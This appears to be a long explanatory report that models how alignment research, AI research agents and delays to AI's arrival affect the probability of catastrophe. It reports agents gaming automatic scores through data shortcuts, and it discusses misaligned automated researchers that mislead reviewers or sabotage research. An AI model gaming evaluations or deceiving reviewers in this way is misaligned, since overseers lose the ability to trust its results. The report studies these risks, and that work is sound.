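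Sherburn's own data give reason for caution, because the final scores that models reach have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration at the end of 2025. Alignment may need results that no expert could reach, rather than expert results reached sooner. The tasks also specify the research problem in advance, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

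### AI agents working on alignment

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 an alignment problem. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The strong model scores 0 if it does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

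Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, and closed 0.23 of the performance gap. The agents closed 0.97 of it within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents started from the human result, according to Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, a summary of the experiment. They also worked more hours, if the two people kept to eight-hour days, which would total about 112 hours. Even so, the agents closed most of a gap that the earlier methods had left largely open.

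The experiment gives some evidence about crowding. Wen and colleagues compared a team of nine agents that each received a different research direction with a team of nine that received none. They sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and found that the undirected agents soon concentrated on a few, such as having a model train on its own output. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. Crowding among AI researchers therefore seems real, but a manager can easily reduce it by assigning directions, which Soares found impossible with human research leaders. Because the teams were the same size, the comparison doesn't yield an estimate of λ.

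The results carried over unevenly to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a point, which was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences was too crude, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. The original experiments used a weak model with half a billion parameters and a strong one with four billion. The loss of almost all the gain on Claude Sonnet 4 is a small example of the transfer loss in Gan's equation.

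*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports better transfer. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. They searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and tried again. Each fault had several public tests, such as the three for privacy violations, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026).

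The best methods also reduced the faults on tests the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of the 28 experienced human researchers, but each researcher had at most eight hours, so the comparison is better evidence about quick work on a defined problem than about a long project. Starting the agents with the humans' ideas did not improve the agents' results. Assigned directions helped a great deal in the weak-to-strong experiment, but perhaps because they kept the agents working on different approaches rather than because the ideas were especially good.

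Both experiments used problems whose solutions could be scored. AI models do much worse when asked which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong and fairly consistent preferences. Human researchers agree with the resulting labels an estimated 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 50 percent for guessing. The model did only modestly better than chance, and with so few pairs its result has a standard error of about 5 points.

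In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness across four research areas. They gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test favors conventional ideas, because a proposal better than anything people published would also score badly. The result still counts against the view that current models could direct a field as well as its members do.

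The effect on total progress depends on how measurable and unmeasurable work combine. Suppose alignment researchers spend 40 percent of their time on problems with a reliable score, and AI makes that work 20 times as fast. Total progress becomes 8.6 times as fast if each kind of work adds protection independently, but only 1.6 times as fast if every advance needs both kinds in their present proportions. Wen and colleagues hope that handing over the measurable problems will free people for vaguer and riskier research. In this example, moving all of their time to that research would speed it up by two thirds.

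### Checking the results

Extra AI labor is useful only if someone can tell good results from bad ones. Suppose agents produce 1,000 claimed advances in alignment, of which 50 are sound, and reviewers judge each one correctly 90 percent of the time. They accept 45 sound results and 95 unsound ones, so about a third of what they accept is sound. If they are right 99 percent of the time, that share rises to 84 percent. Ten times as many agents would produce ten times as many accepted results of each kind, so the share would stay the same.

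Careful review also takes time. If a lab's reviewers can examine 200 results a year and its agents already produce 200, more agents add nothing unless they are better or can take over some of the checking. At that point λ for AI labor is effectively zero, even if the agents never duplicate one another's work.

Automatic scores remove this limit on problems that have them, but agents may raise the score without solving the problem. In the weak-to-strong experiment, some agents found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, so they could predict the right labels without the weak teacher's supervision. Others grouped programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more errors. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such shortcuts from the data beforehand. Restricting how often agents could submit answers helped only when the cap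 was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. Designing an evaluation for deception, for example, requires a view of what counts as deception and how a model might hide it. With a flawed evaluation, agents could quickly produce high scores while S hardly rose.

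An unreliable reviewer is more dangerous if the AI researcher is misaligned. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets their errors pass. The example of 1,000 results assumes that reviewers miss unsound results at random. A capable model trying to mislead them could make the mistakes they were least likely to notice.

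The AI Futures Project has proposed allowing companies to use only older models for AI research. One advantage it cites is that the rule would delay the point at which models can sabotage research and align their successors to themselves. The rule could also keep the most capable models from working on alignment, so the AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research. That exemption would make alignment research more productive but bring back some of the danger.

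The yield σ(F) may therefore rise for a while and then level off or even fall, which Gan's exponential form does not allow. More capable models are better subjects and better workers, but if people can no longer check their work or trust them, a month of research at high capability might add less protection than a month at moderate capability.

### Which extra months are worth most

If research yields more as models become more capable, a delay produces more knowledge when it extends the period in which capable models are available. Suppose research adds 0.3 to S each year until AI agents can do much of the work, and 1.5 a year after that. Suppose also that these agents are three years away and dangerous AI is five years away.

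| How arrival moves back by a year | Added to S | Reduction in later hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Useful agents also arrive a year later | 0.30 | 26 percent |
| Every stage takes 20 percent longer | 0.78 | 54 percent |
| Useful agents arrive on time | 1.50 | 78 percent |

All three delays move the arrival date from year five to year six. A chip shortage that held back every model would resemble the first or second row, while a limit on capability research after the agents appeared would resemble the third. The value of the extra year depends on when the useful models arrive, so a forecast that dangerous AI will come a year later than expected is not enough to estimate it.

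The AI Futures Project uses this reasoning to criticize fixed limits on the share of compute for capability research. Most of the time gained by such limits comes at relatively low levels of capability, but time is more valuable later because smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk, which would let companies advance as long as they could show that doing so was safe, and then spend longer with capable models.

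Late months also have disadvantages. The models in use during the delay are more dangerous, and knowledge gained late can't protect against hazards that have already passed. In Gan's calibration, tripling the yield does not by itself make a later pause better than an immediate one. Waiting has a clear advantage only if early knowledge also fades.

The level of the yield matters as well as its slope. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want to slow AI down and expect AI to help with alignment, but they disagree about how much time is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that very small risks would require many years of slowdown, even with AI systems accelerating safety research. Lifland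 does not think the field is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

A roughly threefold difference in yield could account for much of this disagreement. Reducing a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to 1 percent means dividing the cumulative hazard by 138, which takes 4.9 units of protection. At Gan's baseline yield of 1.03 units a year, researchers would need 4.8 extra years, not counting the danger that accrues while they work. At three times that yield, they would need 1.6 years.

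## From alignment knowledge to a lower chance of catastrophe

The estimates of 4.8 and 1.6 extra years assume that research at a given yield removes the same share of the remaining hazard no matter how much it has already removed. People who see the alignment problem differently would use a different success curve, s(R), to convert knowledge at arrival into a probability of avoiding catastrophe.

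The table compares four curves. One is a threshold at three units of knowledge. The other three all give a 25 percent chance of success at one unit and a 50 percent chance at two.

| Knowledge at arrival | Threshold | S-curve | Logarithmic | Equal proportional cuts in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent | 10 percent | 0 percent | 6 percent |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
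| 3 | 100 | 75 | 65 | 71 |
| 4 | 100 | 90 | 75 | 84 |
| 8 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 98.9 |

At four units, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent on the S-curve, 16 percent with proportional cuts in hazard and 25 percent on the logarithmic curve. Even a perfect measurement of the second unit's effect would not have shown which of these to expect.

### What each shape assumes

A threshold fits a problem for which a partial solution is worth nothing, like a proof with a missing step or the plan with ten stages of inquiry. Extra knowledge matters only if the field would otherwise fall short and the addition is enough to reach the threshold. If the threshold is 3 units and researchers would otherwise reach 2.9 by the arrival date, another 0.1 raises the chance of success from 0 to 100 percent. The same 0.1 changes nothing if they would otherwise reach 2.5 or 3.5.

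Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, so s(R) rises gradually rather than in a single step. If D is the unknown amount of knowledge that alignment requires, s(R) is the probability that D is no greater than R. A smooth curve can therefore describe either a single all-or-nothing problem of uncertain difficulty or a problem that researchers can solve bit by bit.

The usual S-curve is the logistic function,

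s(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀))),

where R₀ is the knowledge that gives even odds and l sets the steepness. Each unit of knowledge multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, which is three in the table. This shape suits someone who has a rough idea of how much knowledge is enough and thinks large errors in either direction are unlikely. It also suits safeguards that depend on one another, so that early ones do little alone and late ones deal with rare cases. The slope is l · s · (1 − s), so extra knowledge helps most when the chance of success is 50 percent.

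On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of knowledge adds the same number of percentage points, so an extra unit of knowledge helps most when there is little of it. This shape is natural for someone who doesn't know, even to the nearest factor of ten, how hard the problem is.

The assumption that each unit of research cuts the hazard by the same proportion suits a danger made up of many separate flaws. Suppose an AI system has 100 hidden flaws, any of which would be fatal, and each unit of research has an even chance of removing each remaining flaw. After five units, about three flaws are left on average. The chance that none is left is 4 percent after five units, 46 percent after seven and 82 percent after nine. A small proportional cut in the cumulative hazard, H, raises the chance of success in proportion to H · e^(−H). The gain is greatest at H = 1, when the probability of catastrophe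 is 63 percent. At higher risks, fixing one flaw usually leaves another that is just as fatal. Gan uses this functional form.

Bostrom uses a similar rule, in which each year of safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe at launch by a fixed fraction, whereas Gan's rule cuts the hazard. The two rules give nearly the same results when the risk is small. When the probability is 99.6 percent, halving it brings it down to about 50 percent, but halving the hazard brings it down only to 94 percent. A pessimist who adopts Bostrom's rule will therefore expect the first few years of research to reduce the risk much more than one who adopts Gan's.

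### Logarithmic returns from unknown difficulty

The logarithmic curve has the most explicit derivation of the four. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in a 2014 essay on problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Cotton-Barratt treats each as a one-off problem with a difficulty D, meaning that spending D resources solves it completely and spending less achieves nothing.

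Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of D should spread their belief widely. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of difficulties should hold more than 30 percent of the probability. On a logarithmic scale, such a belief will usually look like a broad, smooth hill, and a flat box is a fair approximation to its middle. A flat box on a logarithmic scale means that D is equally likely to lie in any doubling within the range. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time the field has spent z is

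ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

The resources here are effort, such as dollars or researcher-years. If knowledge grows in proportion to effort, the same formula gives success as a function of knowledge.

Suppose alignment could take anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely to contain the true amount. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 raises the chance of success as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, which takes a thousand times as much work. Estimated at the outset, the chance that one extra researcher-year solves the problem is about 1 in 9,200 after the first 1,000 researcher-years and 1 in 921,000 after the first 100,000.

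That last figure rises to about 1 in 460,000 if the field has already spent 100,000 researcher-years and failed, because failure rules out the lower half of the box and leaves all the probability in the upper half. A field that has failed at one level of effort should therefore be somewhat more hopeful about its next year than its original plan implied, though still far less hopeful than at the start.

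#### The ends of the range

The main objection is that the range must end somewhere, because if every doubling from zero to infinity were equally likely, the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges this and recommends the box only for the middle of the range, so the result depends on two endpoints that nobody has measured.

The upper end has a fairly small effect on the value of a doubling because it enters through a logarithm. In the example, reducing the upper end from 10 million researcher-years to 100,000 would raise the value of a doubling from 7.5 points to 15, while increasing it to 10 billion would reduce the value to 4.3. Changing the upper end by a factor of 100,000 therefore changes the value of a doubling by a factor of only 3.5.

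*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) builds on this point. It measures a problem's tractability as p/ln(y/z), where z is the effort so far and p is the chance of a solution by the time effort reaches y. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumes yearly spending of $5 billion, a yearly benefit of $1 trillion and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. On these assumptions, each extra dollar has an expected benefit of $22. If an even chance required 10,000 times as much, the benefit would fall only to $11. But the benefit is proportional to p, so someone who cuts p by a factor of ten because they think alignment is probably impossible must also cut the value of all alignment research by a factor of ten.

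A modeler can also leave out the upper end. If people know nothing about the scale of a problem, each doubling of effort should have the same chance of success, given that all earlier effort has failed. This leads to a Pareto distribution. With a 7.5 percent chance for each doubling, a field that started at 1,000 researcher-years would have a 40 percent chance of success by 100,000 and 65 percent by 10 million, compared with 50 and 100 percent under the box. The two distributions differ little at first but a great deal later, so a modeler who expects effort to grow a thousandfold, for instance through AI labor, has to choose carefully between them.

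The formula can be more misleading at the lower end, because people can often see that a solution is not close. An extra $100 will not produce a fusion reactor today, whatever the formula implies for very small amounts. Cotton-Barratt also considers a task with an unpredictable part and a routine part of known size. The task cannot be finished before the routine part is done, so the probability of success stays at zero until then and may rise steeply just afterward. Alignment may be like this if every solution needs years of testing and adoption. If researchers instead already know a slow method that is certain to work, the probability jumps to 100 percent at the point where that method would finish.

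#### Many problems instead of one

The derivation so far concerns a single problem of unknown difficulty, where expected progress is logarithmic in effort but actual progress comes all at once, when the problem is solved. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that actual progress can also be roughly logarithmic in a field with many separate problems, provided that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and the benefit of solving a problem doesn't depend much on how hard it is. If researchers then work from the easiest problem to the hardest, each doubling of total effort solves about as many problems as the previous one.

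The pattern doesn't depend on researchers knowing which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, and had researchers work on all of them in parallel. Under exact logarithmic returns, an extra unit of effort would be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200, but in the simulation it was worth about a quarter as much. The gap widened between 1,000 and 2,000 units as the field ran out of problems, with the value of extra effort falling by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

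This version fails when one discovery matters far more than the rest, and it is unreliable at the beginning and end of a field. Both problems could easily apply to alignment. Many researchers consider it a young field, and some think most of its value lies in one central result.

#### Which arrival dates deserve the most work

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies the logarithmic curve to AI safety. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, an extra year of work helps most in scenarios where the least work will be done. If advanced AI arrives early, there will be less time for research, so extra work aimed at that scenario can be valuable even if it is unlikely.

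A few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave a median estimate that AI within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the 50 years after that. They expected the later scenario to receive ten times as much relevant work in total, and judged present work 1.5 times as well aimed if AI came early. Multiplying these estimates (0.22 × 10 × 1.5) gives extra work on the early scenario about 3.3 times the value of extra work on the later one. In an alternative model, where work done now attracts more work later, extra work on the later scenario is instead about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on the early one.

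Cotton-Barratt warns that the results of both models depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. Assuming an S-curve instead could overturn the first result, even with the same estimates. In the table of four shapes, going from no knowledge to one unit adds 15 points on the S-curve, and going from one unit to two adds 25. So if the field would still have almost no knowledge in an early-arrival scenario, extra work would achieve less there than in a scenario with more time.

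### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022) built one of the few models that join a production function for alignment research to an explicit success curve. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, they used it to study how quickly a funder who controlled all the money for reducing AI risk should spend it. In the model, unspent money earns interest, and spending buys either research or influence over AI developers.

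With the symbols changed slightly to avoid a clash with those used above, the stock of research follows

dR/dt = x^η · R^α − δ · R.

- x is yearly spending on research.
- η sets how progress responds to spending, as λ does for staff. At their value of 0.3, doubling the spending raises the rate of progress by 23 percent.
- R^α is a price term and plays the part of knowledge feedback. If α is positive, existing research makes further research cheaper. They set α to 0, with a 90 percent range from −1.5 to 1.
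- δ is the share of existing research that loses its value each year, which they set at 3 percent.

The rate of loss looks low by their own reasoning. They guess that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived in 2050. Over 28 years, that is a loss of about 4 to 15 percent a year, although research on other subjects may stay useful for longer. Cook chose the values and reports spending at least five minutes on each, and sometimes only five.

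Influence follows a similar equation but is harder to buy and to keep. Its spending exponent is 0.2, and the stock loses 25 percent a year because the labs that funders influence may fall behind others. An additional factor raises the price of influence as other groups compete for it, until a dollar buys a fiftieth of what it bought in 2015. But existing influence makes further influence cheaper, with a price exponent of 0.3.

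Research and influence then combine into preparedness, Z, through a CES function:

Z = [γ · R^ρ + (1 − γ) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here I is influence and γ is the weight on research. Cook and Corlouer set ρ to 0.3, an elasticity of substitution of about 1.4, because they think that alignment is mainly a technical problem but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing developers. At this value, research alone can make up for a lack of influence, though less and less efficiently.

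The probability of success if AGI arrives at a given moment is a logistic function of preparedness at that moment. The user of the model sets the curve by choosing its steepness, l, and the probability of success if AGI arrived immediately. The last two columns below follow from the three cases Cook and Corlouer compare.

| Difficulty | Success if AGI arrived in 2022 | Steepness l | Extra preparedness needed for even odds | Gain from the first extra unit |
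|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 percent | 0.20 | 5.5 units | 3.9 points |
| Medium | 10 percent | 0.10 | 22 units | 0.9 points |
| Hard | 4 percent | 0.05 | 64 units | 0.2 points |

The hard case has a worse starting position and a flatter curve, and the first unit of preparedness is worth a twentieth of what it is in the easy case. The funder maximizes the chance of success averaged over possible arrival dates, discounted by 2 percent a year for other disasters that could make the work irrelevant.

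Cook and Corlouer also point out that the curve may not apply in every possible world, because AGI may go well or badly whatever anyone does. If each of those cases has a 30 percent probability, preparedness matters only in the remaining 40 percent. Every gain on the curve then shrinks to 40 percent of its size, so a 10-point gain from any source, including time, becomes a 4-point gain. The best spending schedule stays the same because all schedules lose value in the same proportion.

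#### Results and tests

Under the best schedules, the funder spends between about 5 and 35 percent of the available money a year during the 2020s. Cook and Corlouer put the actual rate at no more than 3 percent. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the best schedule improves the funder's discounted chance of success by 12 to 39 percent if the median arrival date is 2030, and by 2 to 12 percent if it is 2050. These are relative gains, so a 39 percent improvement would raise a 20 percent chance to about 28 percent. When Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, near the lower end of the original range.

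Cook and Corlouer then changed some of the inputs separately. One test varied diminishing returns, using research exponents of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45 with matching changes to the influence exponent. Weaker diminishing returns favored faster spending, because spending a large amount in one year then wastes less of it.

Another test compared research that becomes more serial as it accumulates (α = −0.5) with research that becomes easier to divide (α = 0.5). Both called for faster spending than the neutral case. Cook and Corlouer found the serial result surprising and left it for later work. One possible reason is that their equation has no separate constant for productivity, so changing α also changes how much research a dollar buys at the start. With a stock of 25 units, for example, R^α is 0.2 at α = −0.5 and 5 at α = 0.5. The test therefore varies the field's starting productivity as well as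 the kind of feedback.

"Serial" also has a weaker meaning here than in the argument about serial time. A negative α makes each unit of research more expensive, but a funder with enough money can still buy any amount of it in a week. The model has no steps with a minimum duration, so the test can't support or refute Soares's claim that some work needs decades.

The test that varies the funder's starting money shows most clearly how the production function and the success curve interact. The baseline is $4 billion, and the figures assume that the funder follows the best schedule for each amount.

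| Starting money | Discounted chance of success | Points added per extra billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 4.4 percent | |
| $400 million | 9.2 percent | 13 |
| $2 billion | 21.9 percent | 7.9 |
| $4 billion | 31.7 percent | 4.9 |
| $6 billion | 38.6 percent | 3.5 |
| $40 billion | 66.8 percent | 0.8 |

The success curve is S-shaped, yet each extra billion dollars adds less value than the last. At η = 0.3, ten times the spending only doubles the speed of research, and this strong crowding outweighs the increasing returns in the early part of the S-curve. The S-shape still affects when to spend. A rich funder can spend heavily to reach the steep part at once, whereas a poor one does better to save and reach it later. The row for $2 billion may be the most realistic, because about half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished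 when the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

The remaining test adds a "fire alarm", a late warning of exactly when AGI will arrive. A six-month warning during which the funder can spend 10 percent of the money raises the discounted chance of success by 36 percent. A one-year warning with 20 percent of the money raises it by 56 percent. A warning also favors faster spending beforehand.

These gains are unreliable. Cook later agreed with Phil Trammell, whose work on patient philanthropy the model cites, that the implementation was "subtly problematic", but had not computed corrected results. One problem is that the effect of changing η depends on the unit of money. Cook and Corlouer assume steeper diminishing returns during the warning, with η falling from 0.3 to 0.05. If the unit is $1 million, spending $100 million a year then produces 1.3 units of research instead of 4.0. If the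 unit is $1 billion, the same spending produces 0.89 units instead of 0.50, so a change meant to slow research speeds it up. The main results assume no warning and don't have this problem.

#### What the results say about delay

All of these results concern when a funder should spend money, given its beliefs about when AGI will arrive. In the hard case, moving the median arrival date from 2030 to 2040 lowers the best spending rate for the 2020s from about 35 percent a year to about 8 percent. But the published comparisons don't isolate how much a later arrival date would improve the chance of success.

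Cook and Corlouer report how far the best schedule outperforms constant spending for each arrival date. In the medium case, that advantage falls from 39 percent with a 2030 median to 12 percent with a 2050 median. A poor schedule therefore does less harm when arrival is later, but extra time could still be valuable, because both schedules could do much better in 2050 than in 2030.

Even the underlying chances of success would need careful interpretation. A later date gives the funder more years of interest as well as more years of research, and at the long-run rate of 8.5 percent money doubles in about eight years. The 2 percent discount has the opposite effect, because it makes a success in 2050 count for less than one in 2030. The model also includes only research that the funder pays for, although universities and companies would keep working during the extra years. Cook and Corlouer expect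 this omission to be the model's biggest weakness for people with long timelines.

Finally, spending in the model can't change when AI arrives. Influence adds only to preparedness, so the model leaves out any benefit of delaying AI. Cook and Corlouer think funders have little power to delay an early arrival and may have more power to delay a late one. A user could still use the equations to study the effect of delay by changing only the arrival date and keeping the spending plan and the discount fixed.

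### One path of risk, two explanations

In the starting-money test, diminishing returns hide an S-curve. More generally, we can't tell from a record of research effort and risk how much of the pattern comes from the production function and how much from the success curve.

Suppose a modeler thinks research proceeds at a steady rate, so R = 1 + 0.2t after t years, and that each doubling of knowledge halves the hazard. Protection is then S = ln R. A colleague thinks the field is running out of ideas, so knowledge grows only as K = ln(1 + 0.2t), but that each unit of knowledge cuts the hazard by the same proportion, so S = K. In both models, the hazard after t years is 1/(1 + 0.2t) of its initial value. If both start with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, they give the same forecasts.

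| Years of research | Knowledge, steady research | Knowledge, slowing research | Probability of catastrophe in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 75 percent |
| 5 | 2 | 0.69 | 50 percent |
| 10 | 3 | 1.10 | 37 percent |
| 20 | 5 | 1.61 | 24 percent |

Similarly, the logarithmic success curve s = a + b · ln R with steady growth in R gives the same chance of success at every date as the linear curve s = a + b · K with logarithmic growth in K.

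Experiments that changed the field's size would not distinguish the two models either. Suppose the staff doubles after year 10 and λ is 1. In the first model, R is 5 rather than 4 by year 15. In the second, the rate of progress is 0.2 · e^(−K) before the expansion and 0.4 · e^(−K) afterward, so K is ln 5 rather than ln 4 by the same year. In both, the hazard falls to a fifth of its starting value. The models differ only in their units for knowledge, and any change of units that preserves order gives another model that predicts the same hazard.

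The value of a delay depends on how effort and time affect risk, and the two modelers agree on that relationship. Someone who wants only that value therefore doesn't have to decide whether research is slowing down or becoming less useful.

Taking the two halves from different models can greatly change the result, even if each half looks reasonable by itself. The original models agree on a 24 percent probability of catastrophe after 20 years. Combining steady progress from the first model with equal hazard cuts per unit from the second leaves out diminishing returns altogether, and the probability falls to 2.5 percent. Combining the second model's slowing research with a logarithmic rule for protection, S = ln(1 + K), counts diminishing returns twice, and the probability rises to 41 percent.

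Modelers can make the same mistake with Cotton-Barratt's curve, which gives the chance of success for a given amount of effort and so already includes the growing difficulty of finding answers. If they first convert effort into knowledge with a negative φ and then apply the logarithmic curve to that knowledge, they count the difficulty twice.

The effect of losing a given percentage of knowledge also depends on the units used to measure it. If a new AI design makes 20 percent of the stock useless in year 20, the hazard rises by 25 percent in the model with steady research and by 38 percent in the model with slowing research. An estimate of how fast alignment results go out of date is therefore incomplete without specifying how a unit of results affects risk.

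A measure of knowledge that didn't rely on outcomes would separate the two explanations. For instance, experts could rate how much researchers had learned each year, and a modeler could compare their ratings with the fall in risk. Alternatively, researchers could measure how effort affects risk without measuring knowledge, by recording how often AI systems fail in dangerous ways after different amounts of safety work. That is possible for faults that existing models show, but there are no recorded outcomes for a catastrophe that can happen only once, and only with systems more capable than today's. The shape of the success curve for such a catastrophe therefore remains a judgment about what kind of problem alignment is.

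## What a later arrival date is worth under each assumption

Even without knowing which success curve is right, a modeler can calculate how much a delay would help under each one. Let H₀ be the cumulative hazard with no alignment research, and S(T) the protection that researchers have built up by the arrival date T. Then

H = H₀ · e^(−S(T)) and P = 1 − e^(−H).

One more year of research adds about S′(T) to protection, which lowers the hazard by about H · S′(T). A small cut in the hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe by e^(−H) times as much. The value of a year, measured in probability, is therefore about

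H · e^(−H) · S′(T).

The factor H · e^(−H) depends only on how much danger remains at arrival, and it peaks when the probability of catastrophe is 63 percent. The production function determines S′(T).

The formula is accurate only if a year adds little protection. The next table gives exact reductions, in percentage points, for a year that adds 0.1 to S and for one that adds 1.

| Probability of catastrophe without the extra year | Reduction if the year adds 0.1 | Reduction if the year adds 1 |
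|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 0.5 | 17 |
| 90 percent | 2.4 | 33 |
| 75 percent | 3.5 | 35 |
| 63 percent | 3.7 | 32 |
| 50 percent | 3.4 | 27 |
| 25 percent | 2.1 | 15 |
| 10 percent | 0.9 | 6 |

At 99 percent, the formula would predict a reduction of only 4.6 percentage points for a year that adds 1, about a quarter of the true reduction. For such a year, the probability at which the reduction peaks also rises, to about 79 percent.

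The last column also gives the value of a ten-year delay in which each year adds 0.1. Someone who starts at 50 percent expects 3.4 points from the first year and 27 from all ten, while someone who starts at 99 percent expects 0.5 and 17. Pessimists and moderates who agree about the speed of research therefore disagree proportionally much more about a short delay than about a long one.

### Four assumptions on the same numbers

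To see how much the shape of S(T) matters, suppose four modelers agree that the probability of catastrophe would be 90 percent with no research and 50 percent if AI arrived in year 10. They disagree about how research gets from one to the other:

- Protection grows steadily: S = 0.12t.
- Protection grows as the square root of time, so quadrupling the time doubles it: S = 0.38√t.
- Protection grows logarithmically: S = 0.50 · ln(1 + t), with t in years.
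- Success requires ten stages in sequence, each taking 1.08 years on average. The probability of catastrophe stays at 90 percent until the last stage ends and is zero afterward, so P is 0.9 times the chance that the stages are unfinished.

| Arrival | Steady | Square root | Logarithmic | Ten serial stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Year 3 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 90 |
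| Year 5 | 72 | 63 | 61 | 88 |
| Year 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Year 15 | 32 | 41 | 44 | 10 |
| Year 20 | 19 | 34 | 39 | 1 |

Delaying AI's arrival from year 10 to year 15 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points in the logarithmic case and by 40 in the serial case. The ranking is different if AI would otherwise arrive in year 3, as the next table of reductions in percentage points shows.

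| Assumption | One more year after year 3 | Five more years after year 3 | One more year after year 10 | Five more years after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.0 | 21 | 4.1 | 18 |
| Square root | 3.7 | 15 | 2.0 | 9 |
| Logarithmic | 4.1 | 15 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Ten serial stages | 0.4 | 19 | 10.6 | 40 |

One more year after year 3 is worth about the same in the three cases without stages, and almost nothing in the serial case. But five more years are worth 19 points in the serial case, nearly as much as with steady progress. Multiplying the value of the first extra year by five would give only 2 points.

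In year 10 the three cases without stages have the same remaining hazard, so they differ only because of S′. The rate is 0.120 a year with steady progress, 0.060 in the square-root case and 0.046 in the logarithmic one.

The comparison understates how much diminishing returns reduce the value of a delay, because it makes every field reach 50 percent by year 10. This requires the logarithmic field to start about four times as fast as the steady one. If the modelers instead agreed that research now adds protection at a rate of 0.12 a year, the logarithmic field would still face an 82 percent probability of catastrophe in year 10 and 81 percent in year 15. The five extra years would then be worth 1.4 points, compared with 18 under steady progress. Modelers who agree on the current pace of research can therefore disagree much more about the value of a delay than modelers who agree on the risk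 in year 10.

The serial result is just as sensitive to how long each stage takes. If each stage takes twice as long, the probability of catastrophe is 88 percent in year 10 and 75 percent in year 15, so the same delay lowers it by 13 percentage points instead of 40. When the problem is serial, a delay is very valuable only if it covers the years when researchers are likely to finish.

### Growing effort

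The logarithmic case assumes constant effort. If effort grows exponentially instead, each additional year eventually adds the same amount of protection. Let E be total effort so far, measured in units of the first year's starting rate, so that protection is S = k · ln(1 + E). If yearly effort grows at a continuous rate g, total effort eventually grows at that rate too. Its logarithm then rises by g each year, and protection rises by k · g.

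With k = 0.5, each year adds the following protection:

| Year | Constant effort | Effort growing 20 percent a year | Effort doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 10th | 0.048 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| 20th | 0.024 | 0.093 | 0.35 |
| 30th | 0.016 | 0.092 | 0.35 |

After the first few years, a growing field with logarithmic returns looks much like a field of constant size with steady returns. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the effective altruism community, which includes many people who fund or do AI safety work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If alignment effort grew at those rates, each year would eventually add between 0.048 and 0.112.

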